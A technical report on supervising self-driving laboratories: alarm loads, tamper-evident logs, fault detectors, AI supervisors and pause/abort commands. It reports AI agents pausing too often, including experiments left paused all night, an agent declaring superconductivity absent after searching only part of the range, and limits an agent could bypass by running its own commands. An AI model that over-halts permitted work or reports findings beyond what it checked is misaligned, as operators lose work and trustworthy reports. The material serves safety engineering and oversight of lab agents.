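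Twelve alarms an hour are manageable only if each one takes little time to handle. If each response takes five minutes, as the previous section assumed, twelve alarms fill the hour, and at ten minutes each, six are enough to fill it.

False alarms also make people stop trusting the system. Wickens and Dixon (2007), in *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, compared earlier experiments and found that warning aids were worse than no aid when they were right less than about 70% of the time.

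The RoboChem-Flex operators had trouble with the number of routine messages. Checking every two to five minutes produces 288 to 720 lines a day if the software prints a line for each check. The operators told the agent to keep checking at that rate but report only changes, alerts and the analysis of each finished run. They expected this to reduce the output to between 20 and 80 lines a day. They did this partly because a language model, such as the one behind the agent, can take only a limited amount of text into account at once.

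They also asked for a heartbeat, a brief signal every 30 to 60 minutes showing that the monitor is still running. Without one, a monitor with nothing to report looks the same as one that has crashed. Möller and colleagues mention that operators also asked the agent whether its monitors were still running. If the dashboard displayed the time since the last heartbeat, operators could see this at a glance.

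One fault can set off many alarms. If a shared chiller fails, ten flasks may produce ten temperature alarms within minutes. A good screen groups these under the chiller so the operator can deal with the cause first.

### How many runs one person can supervise

Researchers who study how people control several robots use a simple estimate:

number of robots = neglect time / interaction time + 1

A robot's neglect time is how long it can work without attention, and its interaction time is how long a person then spends on it. If a run takes 47 minutes and reviewing its result takes five, one person could supervise about ten such runs at once. Five minutes may be too little, since human reasoning took 34.7 person-hours for 160 experiments, or 13 minutes each, in a catalyst campaign that Möller and colleagues cite. At 13 minutes per result, one person could supervise about four runs.

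Both figures are probably too high. When Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, accounted for the time drones spend waiting for their operator, the number of drones they predicted one operator could control fell by up to 67%. The drones waited mainly because operators had lost track of the situation. A reduction of that size would leave about three of the ten runs, or one of the four.

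Giving some of the reviewing to an AI agent reduces the work for people. In the catalyst campaign, a language model needed only about an hour of reasoning in total, at twice the experimental throughput. But it also made silent errors that only human inspection caught, so someone still had to read the results.

The estimate also assumes that runs need attention one at a time, but a power cut or a failed chiller affects many at once. Suppose that several flasks lose their cooling together and that each needs five minutes of one person's time, with detection and shutdown as in the previous section. Within half the process safety time, that person can deal with three flasks if the mixtures are at 100 °C, but only one if they are at 110 °C. Any further flasks need automatic stops. For runs whose faults can wait without causing harm, such as a dropped vial of salt water, the alarm rate limits the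 number of runs, which can be much higher.

### Logs that allow a run to be reconstructed

After a failure, people have to work out what happened and in what order. RoBridge adds an entry to a ledger whenever the robot's state changes. The entry records who or what made the change, the action, the time, and a hash of the robot's complete state before and after. A hash is a short code calculated from data, and it changes if the data is altered. Each entry also contains a hash of the previous entry, so editing or removing an entry breaks the chain from there on, and RoBridge can report the first broken entry. Someone with full control of the robot's computer could still alter an entry and recalculate the later hashes. A laboratory can guard against this by regularly copying the latest hash to another machine.

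Remote users have personal keys, technicians sign in at the robot, and RoBridge records its own decisions under a separate identity, so an investigator can tell from the ledger whether a technician or the software restarted the robot. When RoBridge concludes that an experiment has died, it records the type of fault, how often that fault has occurred and the program's error trace.

Zhang and colleagues want to log every observation, proposal, safety decision, command and reply on the path from the model to the device, each with an identifier that links it to the event that caused it. If the cooling on a flask never started, the agent may not have asked for it, a safety check may have blocked the request, or the chiller may have failed to respond. Each of these failures needs a different fix. The design is still largely a proposal. The team has an initial version of the control software but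 has not completed hardware and safety tests.

Óptima also ran experiments on RAISE, a robot that measures the angle at which droplets meet a surface. RAISE's messages carry no identifiers, so Möller and colleagues ran only one experiment at a time on it, which slowed the work but ensured that no result could be matched to the wrong recipe.

An investigator can also get the order of events wrong if the devices' clocks disagree. Suppose the log shows a temperature alarm at 2:24:50 and the pump stopping at 2:25:10, suggesting that the interlock worked. If the thermometer's clock was 40 seconds slow, the alarm really came 20 seconds after the pump stopped, so something else stopped the pump. Zhang and colleagues propose recording each device's own time, the known differences between the clocks, and the time on a central clock that only counts forwards. Time zones cause a similar problem. RoBridge's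 record of one run gives the start time as 16:11 in universal time, while the robot's own filename for the same run gives 18:11, local time in the Netherlands.

A log of commands can omit the cause of a failure. When the NMR instrument rejected an acquisition time of 1.64 seconds, the agent changed it to 1.6, one of the values listed in the error message. An operator then suspected that the agent had requested a proton measurement instead of a fluorine one. The agent checked and found that its request had not specified a protocol, so the instrument had probably used its default. The original 1.64 seconds was correct for the fluorine protocol. The log therefore needs to include every setting in force, including defaults.

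## Detecting trouble automatically

A log helps people explain a failure afterwards, but to stop a run in time, software usually has to recognise the trouble itself, since nobody may be watching the screen. The simplest detectors compare one reading with one number. The most complex pass readings and images to an AI model and ask it whether anything is wrong. The table shows how each method could detect trouble in the flask described earlier, which should stay at 60 °C while a pump feeds in a second chemical.

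| Method | Input | Rule | Action | Typical miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed limit | Temperature | Above 75 °C | Stop the pump | The wrong chemical in the feed bottle |
| Rate of change | Recent temperatures | Rising by more than 0.3 °C a minute | Stop the pump | A slow drift |
| Watchdog | Regular signals from the control program | No signal for 30 seconds | Switch off the pump and heater | A program that runs on time with a bad recipe |
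| Predictive limit | Temperature and a model of the reaction | Approaching 75 °C too fast | Reduce the heating or start cooling | A reaction that the model leaves out |
| Camera | Images of the flask | Foam near the neck | Stop the pump and alert someone | Overheating in a clear liquid |
| AI supervisor | Readings, images and logs | The model judges that something is wrong | Pause and ask a person | A fault whose cause is not in the data |

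### Fixed limits and rates of change

A fixed limit needs only a sensor and one comparison. Engineers can build it into the heater or the pump, where it works even if the agent and the orchestrator have crashed. But it misses every fault that leaves the reading normal, such as a thermometer that has slipped out of the liquid.

The limit also has to suit the step. A ceiling of 75 °C makes sense for a feed at 60 °C, but it would end a normal step at 90 °C and trigger far too late in a step that should stay at 5 °C. Recipes change often in a self-driving laboratory, so the limits have to change with them. If the same agent writes the recipe and the limits, one mistake can make both wrong.

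One solution is to let people set the limits. *HERA* (Gomez, Bittner et al., 2026) describes an agent at Stanford University that makes electrical measurements on graphene devices at very low temperatures. Before each session, the operator runs code that loads the safe range for each voltage. A command outside that range produces an error before any hardware moves. The agent's rules forbid it to change the limits, but it can run commands on the same computer without asking permission. The limits therefore protect the device from a mistaken setting, but they would probably be less effective against an agent that tried to get around them.

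A limit on how fast the temperature rises can give earlier warning. The runaway that starts at 100 °C warms by only 0.3 °C a minute at first and takes more than 13 minutes to become 5 °C too hot, but a rate limit can trigger before then.

Noise limits how much time this saves. If each temperature reading has a random error of about 0.1 °C, the difference between two readings has an error of about 0.14 °C. A rule that compares readings one minute apart and allows a rise of 0.3 °C would then raise a false alarm about once an hour in a flask at a steady temperature. Comparing readings ten minutes apart cuts the error in the rate to a tenth, which practically removes these false alarms. The rule would then catch the runaway after about nine minutes, still several minutes before the fixed limit would.

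A rate limit also triggers during planned heating, so the orchestrator has to suspend it for those steps. It misses a temperature that rises by only a degree an hour, so it works best alongside a fixed limit.

### Watchdogs

Both kinds of limit need fresh readings. If the control program freezes, the readings may stop while the last command stays in force and the pump keeps running. A watchdog covers this case. It is a timer or separate process that acts when an expected signal does not arrive in time.

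*Automation in quantum logic experiments with cold molecular ions* (Karl, Diouf and colleagues, 2025) describes a physics experiment at the University of Basel that uses several watchdogs. The apparatus traps a single charged nitrogen molecule beside calcium ions in a vacuum chamber and probes it with lasers, often with nobody present. Preparing the molecule takes about four minutes and usually fails, with 1,996 of 5,578 attempts succeeding over three months. The software must therefore distinguish ordinary failures from serious ones.

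The software detects trouble partly by timing tasks and partly by counting failures. Each program that receives a command echoes it back, so that the sender can spot a lost or garbled message, and confirms when the task is complete. A parallel process times the task and intervenes if it takes longer than expected, since this may mean a broken device or a lost connection. After a single failure, the software adjusts the settings and tries again. If the same routine keeps failing, it shuts the experiment down by closing the laser shutters, stopping the pulsed laser, turning off the calcium oven and the gas beam, removing the voltages from the trap and ending the remaining programs.

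A computer crash can disable a software timer along with the program it is timing, so the calcium oven and the gas valve also have hardware timers, known as watchdogs. A watchdog typically cuts off its device when a regular signal from the computer stops, whatever the cause. Karl and colleagues gave these two devices the extra protection because they are the most likely to spoil the vacuum, which takes a long time to restore.

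The timeout counts towards the stopping time. If a fault occurs just after the last signal, the watchdog reacts only when the full timeout has passed. The preparation cycle at Basel takes 241 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 91 seconds, so a timer for the whole cycle would have to allow about 500 seconds. Heating the oven takes up to a minute, so a separate timer for that task could expire after two minutes and catch a stuck oven about six minutes sooner.

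A watchdog does not check the quality of the work. The RoboChem-Flex runs that yielded nothing still completed, so no timer would have caught them. At Basel, a slow vacuum leak could begin while every program ran on schedule. An independent system monitors the pressure, but if the pressure crosses a threshold, the system only sends e-mails and text messages, so the outcome would depend on how soon an operator read them. The description of these safeguards does not include how often the timers fired or a test in which someone deliberately made a routine hang.

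### Predictive limits

An interlock at 75 °C does nothing at 74 °C, even if the temperature is climbing fast. A control barrier function, which *Safe-SDL* proposes for self-driving laboratories, tightens gradually as the danger gets closer. It starts from a quantity h that measures the distance to the limit. For the flask, h = 75 − T, where T is the temperature in °C. The flask is within its limit as long as h is zero or more. The software then permits only commands that satisfy

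dh/dt ≥ −γh

The left side is the rate at which the distance changes, and it is negative when the flask is warming. The constant γ determines how much of the remaining distance the flask may use up per minute. For this flask the rule becomes

warming rate ≤ γ × (75 − T)

With γ = 0.1 per minute, the flask may warm by up to 1.5 °C a minute at 60 °C and up to 0.5 °C a minute at 70 °C, but may not warm at all at 75 °C. If it always warmed as fast as the rule permits, it would approach 75 °C without passing it.

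The software needs a model that separates what the experiment does by itself from what the equipment adds. Suppose the reaction alone warms the flask by 0.3 °C a minute, and the agent requests another 0.4 °C a minute from the heater. The flask would then warm by 0.7 °C a minute. If that is too fast, the software picks the permitted command closest to the request.

| Temperature | Warming permitted per minute | What the agent's request becomes |
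| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 °C | 1.5 °C | Unchanged: heat by 0.4 °C a minute |
| 70 °C | 0.5 °C | Heat by 0.2 °C a minute |
| 73 °C | 0.2 °C | Cool by 0.1 °C a minute |
| 75 °C | 0 °C | Cool by 0.3 °C a minute |

When several limits apply at once, such as a temperature, a pressure and the distance between two robot arms, the software looks for the command that satisfies all of them and is closest to the original command.

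A low γ makes the software interfere with more healthy runs, while a high γ requires stronger cooling at short notice. Suppose a flask warms steadily by 0.5 °C a minute. With γ at 0.1, the software intervenes at 70 °C, ten minutes before the flask would reach 75 °C. With γ at 0.5, it intervenes at 74 °C, with two minutes left.

The mathematics guarantees safety only under conditions that a laboratory may not meet. At 73 °C the flask needs cooling, so if the equipment has only a heater, no permitted command exists. The model must also be accurate. If the reaction adds 0.6 °C a minute instead of the predicted 0.3, the software will still allow some heating at 70 °C, and the flask will warm by 0.8 °C a minute instead of 0.5. The model is most likely to be poor for new reactions, and finding those is often the laboratory's purpose.

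The rule also assumes continuous measurement and control, whereas laboratory software sends separate commands and waits for each to finish. *Safe-SDL* therefore adds a simulation that predicts, before each step, how the readings should develop. The software aborts the step if the readings depart significantly from the prediction. A flask at 66 °C would fail this check if the simulation had predicted 60 °C, although it is still well below the interlock temperature. The laboratory has to decide how large a departure is significant, which raises the problem of noise again.

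*Safe-SDL* supports its proposals with safety benchmarks for AI models, an analysis of existing systems and the catalyst case described earlier, in which a simulation rejected the recipe in advance. It reports no hardware trial of its own in which a barrier function corrected an agent's commands during a reaction, but it defines two measures for such a trial: the proportion of safe operations that the software wrongly flags, and the time from detecting a hazard to starting the protective action.

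### Cameras

Some problems are visible on camera before they affect any other reading. A solid may appear in a liquid that should be clear, or two layers may fail to separate. *Closed-Loop* (2025) describes HeinSight 4.0, which uses such cues to control an experiment. Its software finds the vessel in each video frame, distinguishes solid, liquid and air, and measures cloudiness and colour. It works out from changes between frames whether, for example, a powder has dissolved. The system then follows written rules to adjust the run, perhaps by adding solvent until the liquid is clear.

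The developers tried the system on solubility screening and on a method of forming drug particles from a melt, and installed it at two institutions with different robots. The abstract presents these as demonstrations and gives no error rates. The same output could trigger a stop, for instance when solid appears in a tube and could block it. But foam or condensation on the glass might confuse the software, and it might miss a change in temperature, because a clear liquid looks much the same at 60 °C and 90 °C.

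Chemist Eye (Munguia-Galeano, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a system developed at the University of Liverpool, monitors the room rather than the reaction. It uses ordinary and depth-sensing cameras with a vision-language model, an AI model that answers questions about images, to identify people who have collapsed or are not wearing a lab coat. Infrared cameras monitor places where a fire might start, such as a hotplate. When the system detects a hazard, it alerts staff through Slack, a messaging service, and uses the same model to choose where the laboratory's mobile robots should go, since their lithium batteries could make a fire worse.

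The fire detector uses a fixed temperature limit, which was 55 °C in the tests, so the flask at 60 °C would have counted as a possible fire from the start. The infrared camera can measure up to 400 °C, and Munguia-Galeano and colleagues regard anything above that as abnormal for standard organic reactions. A limit that high would avoid most false alarms but give little warning. The system responds by moving robots and sending messages, so someone else has to switch off the hotplate.

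The team recorded data in a real laboratory with three mobile robots and replayed them in simulation, so the robots were not tested on a real fire. For the lab coats, they sorted 2,000 images by hand and compared two models and several ways of asking. The better model was right 74% of the time when asked for a yes or no. Its accuracy rose to 95% when the team asked an open question about what the person was wearing and searched the answer for words such as "coat", and to 97.5% when they combined three questions. With the other model, combining the three questions was slightly less accurate than asking the open question alone. For people kneeling or crawling on the floor, the best result was 97%, with 6.7 seconds per answer. When asked one long question about posture, the same model failed to answer in the requested yes-or-no format 93% of the time.

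Even 97% is low for a camera that checks continuously. One check every 6.7 seconds makes about 540 checks an hour. If the model also erred on 3% of ordinary scenes, it would report about 16 nonexistent accidents an hour. In the abstract of the peer-reviewed version, Munguia-Galeano, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give a figure of 88% for spotting hazards, instead of the preprint's 97%. A 12% error rate would mean about 65 errors an hour.

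The models were much worse at deciding where to send the robots. In the fire tests, they chose acceptable positions in only 28 of 80 trials when they had to find safe places on the map themselves, and some of their choices put robots close to the fire. They succeeded in 36 of 40 trials when ordinary software first drew safety zones around the hazards and removed the positions inside them, so most of the improvement came from a simple distance rule. Munguia-Galeano and colleagues conclude that the models cannot yet be trusted to make safety decisions autonomously and that the system is not ready for full-scale use, though they find it promising for alerting people.

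A camera's error rate also depends on its view. At Basel, image analysis found 97% of the nitrogen molecules present by detecting each one as a dark gap in a row of glowing calcium ions. The same method found 34% in three-dimensional clusters of hundreds of ions, partly because molecules could settle on a plane outside the image. A laboratory that moves a camera or changes a vessel should therefore measure the error rate again.

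### AI models that supervise the run

All these methods respond to something a designer foresaw. An AI supervisor can also react to a pattern nobody wrote a rule for, but may misinterpret it.

Song's agent at the University of Washington, which halted a qPCR at the right moment, had a fairly easy task because the curves it watched rise in a predictable way. A simple rule that stopped the machine once the curves passed a set height might have done nearly as well. Anthropic does not report how many runs the agent supervised, or whether it ever stopped one too early or too late.

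HERA faced a less clear case. The graphene in its devices lies between two electrodes called gates, with a thin insulator on each side. A steep rise in the current leaking through an insulator can be a sign that the insulator is about to fail. During the first leakage check on a three-layer device, the agent found that leakage from the top gate was rising faster than in proportion to the voltage. Every voltage was within the permitted range, so the fixed limits were not triggered. The agent stopped because its instructions were to stop if it had any concern for the safety of the device or the equipment. It notified the operator, and the session returned to a mode in which the operator runs each measurement.

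The operator ruled that the leakage was acceptable and let the agent continue after 11.4 hours. In hindsight this was a false alarm, but a reasonable one, because a failed insulator could have destroyed the device, while the delay only used up equipment time. Pausing to ask would be riskier if a reaction continued during the wait, so the agent would need to bring the flask to a safe state before asking.

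Long waits seem to be common with cautious agents. At QuEra, which builds quantum computers, Claude often stopped for human confirmation before actions it judged even slightly risky, and some experiments stayed paused all night, according to noze's *Model Hardware Standard*, a summary of accounts by Anthropic's partners. QuEra's team still preferred this to an agent that was not cautious enough.

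In the Genentech pilot, the instruments reported a fault when foam disturbed the liquid-level sensors and the measured volumes, but Claude mistook the effects of the foam for a software bug. It tried again in the same well with different settings, which stirred the liquid further and made more bubbles, as both noze and R&D World report. After the researchers explained the cause and told it to move to a clean well and mix less, Claude did so for the rest of the run. The researchers then saved the lesson as reusable instructions.

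The qPCR curves directly showed what the agent had to recognise. HERA's data showed that something was unusual but not whether it mattered, and Genentech's error messages were misleading about the cause. An AI supervisor is therefore more useful for requesting stops than for deciding that a fault is harmless, and it should not be able to override an interlock. A limit on retries would have helped at Genentech, since two failures in the same well are a good reason to stop trying that well, whatever the cause.

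A report that nothing is wrong needs similar care. In a separate experiment, HERA searched a device for superconductivity, found none and concluded that the device did not superconduct. But it had searched only part of the accessible range, and the superconductivity lay just outside that part. According to HERA's written guidance, the agent should count a feature as absent only where the measurement could have revealed it. Likewise, a supervisor that monitors only temperature should report only that the temperature is normal.

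### False alarms and repeated checks

Real faults are rare and checks are frequent, so even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a fault occurs once in 1,000 hours and software checks the experiment every minute, or 60,000 times in that period. If 0.1% of the checks on a healthy experiment raise an alarm, there will be about 60 false alarms. If the software detects 95% of faults, it will raise, on average, about one real alarm for every 60 false ones.

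That amounts to about three false alarms every two days, which a person could handle. But fewer than 2% of the alarms would be real, so people might stop taking them seriously. Automatically aborting the run at every alarm would be worse. A 20-hour incubation like those at Ginkgo would involve 1,200 checks, so a healthy plate would have only a 30% chance of reaching the end.

A more accurate detector would help, but for half of its alarms to be real, it could raise a false alarm in no more than about one of every 63,000 checks. Confirming such a low rate takes thousands of hours of fault-free operation. Trials with induced faults can measure how often a detector catches a fault, but they provide little information about its false alarm rate.

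A simpler remedy is to stop the experiment only after three alarms in a row. If the errors are independent, the chance of three consecutive false alarms is 0.1% × 0.1% × 0.1%, or one in a billion. At one check a minute, that happens about once in 1,900 years. A persistent fault will still trigger the stop, because each check has a 95% chance of detecting it. The rule adds about 2.3 minutes to the average detection time, of which two minutes are for the extra checks and the rest is because a missed check restarts the count.

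Whether a run has time for this depends on the process safety time. The 90-second automatic stop from the earlier section would then take about 225 seconds, which is just under half the time available for the mixture at 120 °C but more than 90% of the time available at 130 °C. Checking every ten seconds would reduce the added delay to about 23 seconds, but readings taken closer together are more likely to share an error.

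Shared errors are the main weakness of the three-alarm rule. Suppose 50 of the 60 false alarms are scattered at random, and the other ten come from a single bubble that sits on a sensor for ten minutes. The rule removes the 50 scattered alarms but still stops the run because of the bubble. That leaves one false stop for each real one, which is much better than 60 but still far more frequent than one in 1,900 years.

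Failures to detect a signal also clustered in neighbouring scans during one real measurement at low current. The software that scores HERA's measurement plans treats such failures as independent, so Gomez and colleagues warn that its score is too optimistic for measurements like this one. Different AI models can also make the same mistake. HERA's five sessions on a four-layer device used two Claude models, and in every session the agent at first misread the same peaks in the data. Asking a second model to confirm an alarm may therefore add less than the calculation suggests.

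Averaging over several images has limits too. The software at Basel reports a molecule only if most frames in a series show the gap. In 500 runs where the final check found no molecule, it still reported one 270 times, although some of these may have been real molecules that escaped before the check. Even so, 88% of its reports were correct, because 80% of the runs analysed contained a molecule. If molecules were as rare as laboratory faults, say in one run out of 100, fewer than 2% of the same software's reports would be correct.

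Sensors that fail for different reasons give more protection than repeated readings from one sensor. A bubble on the thermometer does not affect the weight of the feed bottle or the temperature of the cooling water. If two independent detectors each have a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and both must agree, they will raise only 0.06 false alarms in 1,000 hours, with no added delay. However, both detect a fault at the same check only about 90% of the time. They also have to be independent, which they are not if they share a power supply or a driver.

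The response can also depend on how strong the evidence is. After the first alarm, the software could stop the feed to the flask, which does little harm if the alarm is false and limits the heat if it is real. It could start the cooling and end the run only after the third alarm, or as soon as a second sensor also detects the problem.

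## Commands to pause, cancel and abort a run

To stop the feed after one alarm and end the run after three, the software must be able to stop one thing at a time. If the NMR instrument breaks, a flask on a heater elsewhere can still finish its reaction. If a recipe is wrong, the current run may be harmless, but the runs queued after it would waste reagents. A single stop button would end all this work, so people would probably hesitate to press it on suspicion alone.

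The table shows what eight commands would do in the flask example from the earlier sections. The pump is 25 minutes into a 60-minute feed, the heater is keeping the mixture at 60 °C, and two more runs with the same recipe are queued.

| Command | Sample in the flask | Heat and flow | Queued runs | Can the run resume? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Block new work | Continues to the end | Unchanged | Stay in the queue but do not start | It never stopped |
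| Clear the queue | Continues to the end | Unchanged | Deleted | It never stopped |
| Pause at the next boundary | Finishes the current step, then waits | The feed runs to its end; the heater stays on | Wait | Yes, if the mixture tolerates the wait |
| Hold conditions | Waits at once, partly reacted | The feed stops; the heater and stirrer stay on | Wait | Yes, for a limited time |
| Skip a step | Continues without that step | Depends on the step | Unchanged | It continues with a changed recipe |
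| Isolate one instrument | Waits if it needs that instrument | That instrument stops; the others continue | Only runs that need the instrument wait | Yes, after a repair or on another instrument |
| Abort one run | Usually lost | The feed and heater stop; cooling starts | Unchanged | No |
| Abort the campaign | Usually lost, as in all other active runs | Every active run shuts down | Deleted | No |

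Blocking new work does not disturb the current run, so it is a good first response to a vague suspicion. Aborting one run leaves the queue intact, so the next run with the same faulty recipe would still start unless someone also cleared the queue.

A pause at the next step boundary can take a long time to take effect. The feed is a single step, so the pump would deliver the remaining 35 mL before pausing. If the recipe divided the feed into 5 mL portions, the pause would take effect within five minutes. *PUDA* (Ren, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes control software built from small commands like these, each of which makes a device perform one action, such as dispensing a set volume. Some boundaries are bad places to wait, such as the moment between adding a reagent and starting the stirrer, so the recipe's author has to mark the suitable ones.

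Skipping a step can also be risky. Skipping a repeat measurement loses only data, but without a cooling step, a hot flask could go to the next instrument.

To stop one part of a device while the rest keeps running, the software has to treat that part as a separate unit. The OPC Foundation gives the example of a bioreactor with two vessels, each with its own sensor, motor and program. An operator could stop one culture while the other kept growing.

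Aborting a campaign has to stop both the robot and the program that chooses the experiments. In the RoboChem-Flex campaign, that program was an optimiser running as a separate service. By default, the campaign script paused the optimiser when the script ended, which prevented new recipe suggestions but would not have stopped a run already on the robot.

### States and transitions

Control software usually represents these commands as a state machine, a list of the states the equipment can be in and the permitted transitions between them. Each command is valid only in certain states. For example, "resume" is valid for a paused pump but not for one shutting down after a fault.

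OPC UA LADS, the OPC Foundation's standard for connecting laboratory devices to software, defines a state machine in which a device is running, stopping, stopped, aborting, aborted or clearing a fault. The running state has twelve substates, and the device carries out its protocol in the one called Execute.

The standard has two kinds of pause. According to the OPC Foundation, a device *holds* when the cause is internal, such as a reagent running low, and *suspends* when the cause is external, such as a fault in the next instrument. In both cases it stops processing but may maintain the temperature, oxygen or pH that the samples need. A suspended device may resume without an operator once the external problem clears.

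An abort is possible at any time and brings the device to a rapid, safe stop. A device fault can also trigger one. If someone presses the emergency stop, the device's safety system acts directly and signals the software to enter the aborting state. The OPC Foundation specifies that the device can leave the aborted state only after someone has corrected the fault and sent a command called Clear. Clear puts the device in the stopped state, so the interrupted run cannot resume. A separate command, ToComplete, makes the device go through its normal closing steps early and is probably the closest equivalent to a cancel.

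LADS extends an older industrial model, ISA-TR88.00.02. Schneider Electric's *PackMLLb Enumerations 5*, a reference page for programmers, sorts that model's states into "acting" and "wait" states. Holding, Stopping and Aborting are acting states, in which the machine is still carrying out the command. Held, Stopped and Aborted are the corresponding wait states. A pump in Holding may still be delivering liquid, so an operator should not treat it as paused until it reaches Held.

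### RoBridge's nine phases

RoBridge, which connects remote agents to the RoboChem-Flex robot, has a simpler state machine for the whole robot.

| Phase | Who must act | What is happening |
| --- | --- | --- |
| idle | Agent | RoBridge has no record of the vials in the robot; the agent can request a setup |
| awaiting_setup | Technician | A form is open on the robot's computer, and nothing moves until someone answers it |
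| ready | Agent | A technician has certified the vials, so a campaign can start |
| starting | Robot | The devices are connecting; runs can already join the queue |
| running | Robot, or the agent if the queue is empty | A campaign is active |
| awaiting_action | Technician | The robot has paused during a run and needs help, such as more vials |
| stopping | Robot | The current run is finishing |
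| maintenance | Technician | An operator has reserved the robot for hands-on work |
| error | Agent, which has to request a technician | Someone has to attend to the robot and complete a new setup |

RoBridge checks every request against the current phase. If an agent tries to start a campaign before a technician has certified the vials, RoBridge rejects the request and identifies the missing step, so the agent can request that step without human help.

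The stop command is a cancel in this report's terms, because the current run still finishes. Möller and colleagues note that this "cannot be hurried". When the campaign ends, RoBridge marks any unfinished runs as failed, and the agent has to submit them again. Agents can start and stop campaigns and submit runs, but their listed powers don't include pausing or aborting a single run. A run pauses only when the robot requests help. A technician then corrects the vial record at the robot's computer, and the same run continues.

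The campaign log shows that the agent requested a stop because an old monitoring script had queued a duplicate of the failed first run. RoBridge entered the stopping phase with no run in progress and the duplicate still in the queue. The agent decided not to restart until the robot was ready and the duplicate was gone. A later status showed an empty queue but still only one failed run. Under RoBridge's rule there should have been two, so an investigator would have to check the ledger to find out what happened to the duplicate.

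If the old script is still running, the operator should stop it or block its requests before clearing the queue. Otherwise, the script may fill the queue again. After this incident, the agent had the campaign software changed to protect against duplicate submissions.

The maintenance hold blocks new work without failing any runs, and releasing it restores the previous phase. Möller and colleagues made it harmless so that people would use it whenever they open the robot's enclosure. The hold apparently cannot begin during a campaign, because the phase it restores is always idle, ready or error. Someone who needs to open the enclosure during a run would have to stop the campaign first and wait.

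Only an operator, a user with a higher level of access than an agent, can place or release this hold. The restriction matters because any agent with a valid key can start another campaign once the robot returns to ready after a stop. A person who stops a campaign over a safety concern should therefore ask an operator to add the maintenance hold. Revoking the agent's key blocks its further commands within seconds but does not stop a campaign that is already running.

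### What instruments have to support

An orchestrator can pause an instrument only if the instrument has a command for it. The general LADS definition makes the commands to stop, abort, hold and suspend optional. The OPC Foundation's *LADS ExtendedFunctionalUnit Server Facet* is a profile that manufacturers can choose to support. It makes Start, Stop, Abort and Clear mandatory but leaves all the commands for pausing and resuming optional, so a device can meet the profile without being able to pause.

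LADS requires a device to publish its current state, along with lists of the available states and transitions. Before a run, an orchestrator could use these lists to check that every instrument can enter the Held state and leave it again. The lists do not show what happens to the sample while an instrument is held, so someone still has to test that.

SiLA 2 is another widely used standard for laboratory instruments. SLAS, a professional society for laboratory automation, describes it as a core with additional features. One optional feature lets software pause and resume a running command. According to the feature's text, which appears in the documentation of the laborchestrator software, some commands may not support pausing. The instrument must then return an error, so the orchestrator can detect that the pause failed. A separate optional feature lets software cancel commands.

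In SiLA 2, pausing a command must not change its execution status, so a paused command can still show as "running". A dashboard that reads only this status would mislead its users, so it also has to read a separate list of paused commands. According to UniteLabs, SiLA 2 commands can also report their progress and time remaining, which an operator could use to decide whether to wait for a step to finish or abort it.

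### The Lab Agent Protocol

*LAP* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Lab Agent Protocol, which is designed specifically for AI agents that use instruments. The protocol is a first specification that nobody has yet implemented, so there is no evidence of how well its stops would work.

The protocol adds three states to those of an existing protocol for delegating tasks between agents. A task enters *safety-hold* when it needs a person's approval because it is hazardous, costly or hard to reverse. It enters *sample-wait* while it waits for a sample to arrive from another instrument. It enters *paused-fault* when a hardware interlock trips, and then either resumes automatically or fails.

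Resuming automatically may be reasonable after someone opens and closes the door of an instrument that was only taking a measurement. It would be dangerous for a flask that tripped its interlock at 75 °C and cooled to 74 °C, because the pump would start feeding a mixture that had just overheated. The specification allows both outcomes, so the software for each instrument would need its own rule.

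Under the proposed commands, an agent can send task.cancel, which asks the instrument to end a task in an orderly way, or safety.emergencyStop, which halts the instrument immediately. There is no pause command. The emergency stop bypasses both the queue and reservations, the temporary locks that give one agent sole use of an instrument. An agent whose reservation has expired can still send an emergency stop until the instrument grants a new reservation. Zhu and colleagues reason that a lock or a narrowly written permission should never prevent anyone from halting a runaway instrument.

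The call marks every unfinished task as failed and adds a flag for the emergency stop. The failed status does not describe the materials. The flask could be hot, cold or half full, so whoever uses the instrument next needs a separate report of the flask's condition. Despite its name, the call is an abort in this report's terms, because it needs a working network and working software at the instrument. Zhu and colleagues regard physical interlocks as the last line of defence.

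The protocol can also block new work automatically. A reservation can include a spending limit, and the instrument must reject any task that would exceed it. This could stop an agent from repeating a useless but harmless experiment all night.

| System | Pausing | Ending a run | What is compulsory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OPC UA LADS | Hold or Suspend | ToComplete, Stop or Abort | Stop and Abort in the extended profile; pausing is always optional |
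| SiLA 2 | Pause feature | Cancel feature | Neither |
| Lab Agent Protocol | Only after an interlock trips | Cancel or the emergency call | Instruments would have to obey the emergency call |
| RoBridge | Only when the robot asks for help | Stop, after the current run | Not a standard |

### When a command has taken effect

A successful reply to a stop command may mean only that the other system has received it. In DICOM (2026), the standard for medical imaging systems, a success code for one of the cancel requests means that the system has accepted the request, not that the work has ended. The machine doing the work does not have to comply. In the telescope software of SKAO, an international radio observatory, a subsystem first accepts or rejects an abort command. If it accepts, the control software then waits for the abort to finish.

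The delay may come from the way a program handles requests. CERN's *The Cancellation API* describes a method in which a long calculation checks from time to time whether anyone has asked it to stop. The program can then end tidily, but only at its next check. If a laboratory script checked only between ten-minute measurements, cancelling it could take ten minutes, and if it hung during a measurement, it would never respond.

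Inductive Automation's industrial control software sends pause and cancel messages through the same control thread that runs the steps. A thread is a series of instructions that a computer carries out in order. A step that keeps this thread busy would probably delay its own cancellation.

Suppose an abort command for the flask arrives at 2:25. The orchestrator might accept it within a second and the pump might stop a second later, but the mixture may not cool to 30 °C until 2:37. The dashboard should show "aborting" for those 12 minutes. It should also confirm the result by measurement, for instance by checking that the feed bottle has stopped losing weight. If the pump hasn't stopped after a few seconds, the orchestrator can alert someone or switch off the pump's power.

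### Commands that arrive twice

A sender that gets no reply often resends the command, although the first copy may have worked and only the reply may have been lost. Some commands, such as "Set the pump rate to zero", are idempotent, meaning they have the same result however many times they arrive. "Add 5 mL" is not idempotent, because a second copy doubles the dose. In INTERSECT's *Capability*, part of an architecture for connecting scientific facilities, basic instrument actions are meant to be idempotent, such as moving an object to a specific location.

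Stop commands should also be idempotent, since a worried operator may press the button several times. Pause and resume should be separate commands, because if a single button alternated between them, a second press would restart the pump.

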